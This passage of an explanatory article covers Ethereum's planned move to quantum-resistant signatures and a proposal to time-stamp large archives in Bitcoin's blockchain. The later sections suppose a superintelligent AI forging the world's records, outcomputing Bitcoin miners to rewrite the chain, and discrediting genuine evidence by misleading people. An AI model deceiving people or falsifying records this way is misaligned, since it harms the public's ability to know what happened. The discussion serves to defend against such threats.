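Renewal protects old entries, but a blockchain still in use also has to replace the signatures it accepts for new entries. In September 2026, the Ethereum Foundation's *EF Protocol* (2026) set December 2029 as the target for making Ethereum resistant to quantum computers. The target covers accounts and contracts, validators' votes, and the way Ethereum checks that large batches of data are available. The foundation assumed that a quantum computer could break current signatures as early as 2030, an assumption it described as deliberately aggressive.

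Under the plan, users could change their own accounts to a new kind of signature one at a time, but validators would have to change together. The validators' new signatures would rely only on hash functions, which Ethereum's records already depend on, so they would add no new mathematical assumption about lattices. But *Post-quantum cryptography on Ethereum* gives their size as about 3,000 bytes each, compared with 96 for present signatures, and Ethereum has hundreds of thousands of validators. Unlike present signatures, the new ones are also not easy to merge into one. Developers are therefore building a program to compress the data by a factor of about 250.

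The timetable is tight because the full plan needs five major upgrades, one every 7.2 months, after one that was due in December 2026. If that proves too fast, the foundation has a smaller plan with three upgrades, one a year. The smaller plan would keep Ethereum running, but with weaker guarantees that researchers have not yet fully defined. It would leave out the new validator votes that full finality requires, so it would be a poor substitute for anyone who uses Ethereum as a permanent record.

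The foundation promised not to move the deadline before January 2027, when it will review progress in quantum computing with outside experts. Part of this plan is already out of date. Halvorsen reports that on 6 December Buterin described the roadmap as reworked towards hash-based cryptography. Maldonado (2026), in *Buterin duda de la criptografía de validadores de Ethereum*, adds that the work on validators' signatures has sped up but has no date. December 2029 therefore remains the only published target. But if the undisclosed attack works on ordinary computers, it is no longer safe to judge how much time Ethereum has by when a quantum computer is likely to arrive.

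Polygon, which holds Polymarket's public records, would need a separate upgrade.

### Time-stamping today's archives against a superintelligence

Time-stamps might also protect records from a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Such an AI could perhaps rewrite the world's digital archives so consistently that nobody could tell what had happened. One proposal is to time-stamp large archives now. If the AI later altered a book, the altered copy would not match the hash already in Bitcoin's blockchain.

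The proposal starts with Library Genesis and Sci-Hub, two unauthorised online libraries with about 7 million books and 90 million scientific articles. They distribute their collections as torrents, packages of roughly 100 gigabytes that people download from one another. The torrent files contain a hash of every piece, so a person can time-stamp the whole library without downloading its 100 terabytes. The proposer has hashed these files with two modern functions, SHA-512 and BLAKE3, and submitted the resulting hashes to OpenTimestamps.

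The torrent files use SHA-1, an older hash function for which researchers produced two different files with the same hash in 2017. Forging the books would be harder, because the forger would have to match hashes that already exist, using readable books that agree with one another. Hashing the books directly with several functions would be safer, but anyone who did so would in effect admit to having downloaded them. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library of web pages and other media, is a less awkward place to start. In 2017, Peter Todd time-stamped hashes of about 750 million of its files with a single Bitcoin transaction.

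The plan works only if:

- somebody keeps mining Bitcoin with competitive machines while AI becomes superintelligent
- the hash functions remain mostly unbroken
- people preserve the published hashes and the time-stamp proofs
- people preserve the torrent files, whose exact layout determines the hashes
- people preserve the actual contents of at least one torrent

An ordinary disk failure could defeat the last three, even without an AI's involvement. A hobbyist can store one torrent, but the full collection needs institutions to store it, and copyright law discourages them from doing so. SHA-256 is another weak point. Writing the longer hashes directly into a Bitcoin transaction would avoid OpenTimestamps' use of SHA-256, but Bitcoin itself also relies on it.

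A superintelligence might simply outcompute the miners. Suppose it has m times the computing power of everyone else and wants to replace the last T years of blocks, and that the other miners' power has been constant. After t years, it has done work worth mt years of theirs, while their chain contains T + t. It draws level when

mt = T + t, or t = T/(m − 1)

An attacker with 11 times the other miners' combined computing power could replace ten years of blocks in one year. With 101 times their power, it would need about five weeks. The real times would be shorter because miners had less power in the past.

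An attack that replaced Bitcoin's existing chain with a new one would be hard to hide. Bitcoin's software follows the chain with the most computational work, but a historian doesn't have to. Anyone who had saved the old block summaries could show that a different chain existed before, and matching copies held by rival governments, libraries and companies would be strong evidence against the new chain.

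An AI that controlled every computer and archive could replace every copy of the books and the blockchain, along with the programs that check them, and no hash would help. One commenter suggested beaming the data at stars and reading the faint echoes decades later, since a forger on Earth could not alter the signal on its way, but nobody knows how to detect such an echo. Time-stamps are more useful against a forger who can fabricate a convincing library but cannot alter a disk in a locked cupboard or a hash printed on paper.

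The strongest argument against the plan is that persuading people would be easier than either attack. Suppose that in 2060 everybody in Brookfield believes Hale won the 2027 election, but a time-stamped copy of the clerk's certificate shows that he lost. An AI could discredit the certificate without altering it, by telling people that someone had broken the hash function years ago or that the clerk had lied. Few people would know how to check a Merkle tree, and most would probably ask an AI to do it. A sceptic with an independent computer could still confirm that the certificate was old, but would then have to convince neighbours who trusted their memories more than a file.
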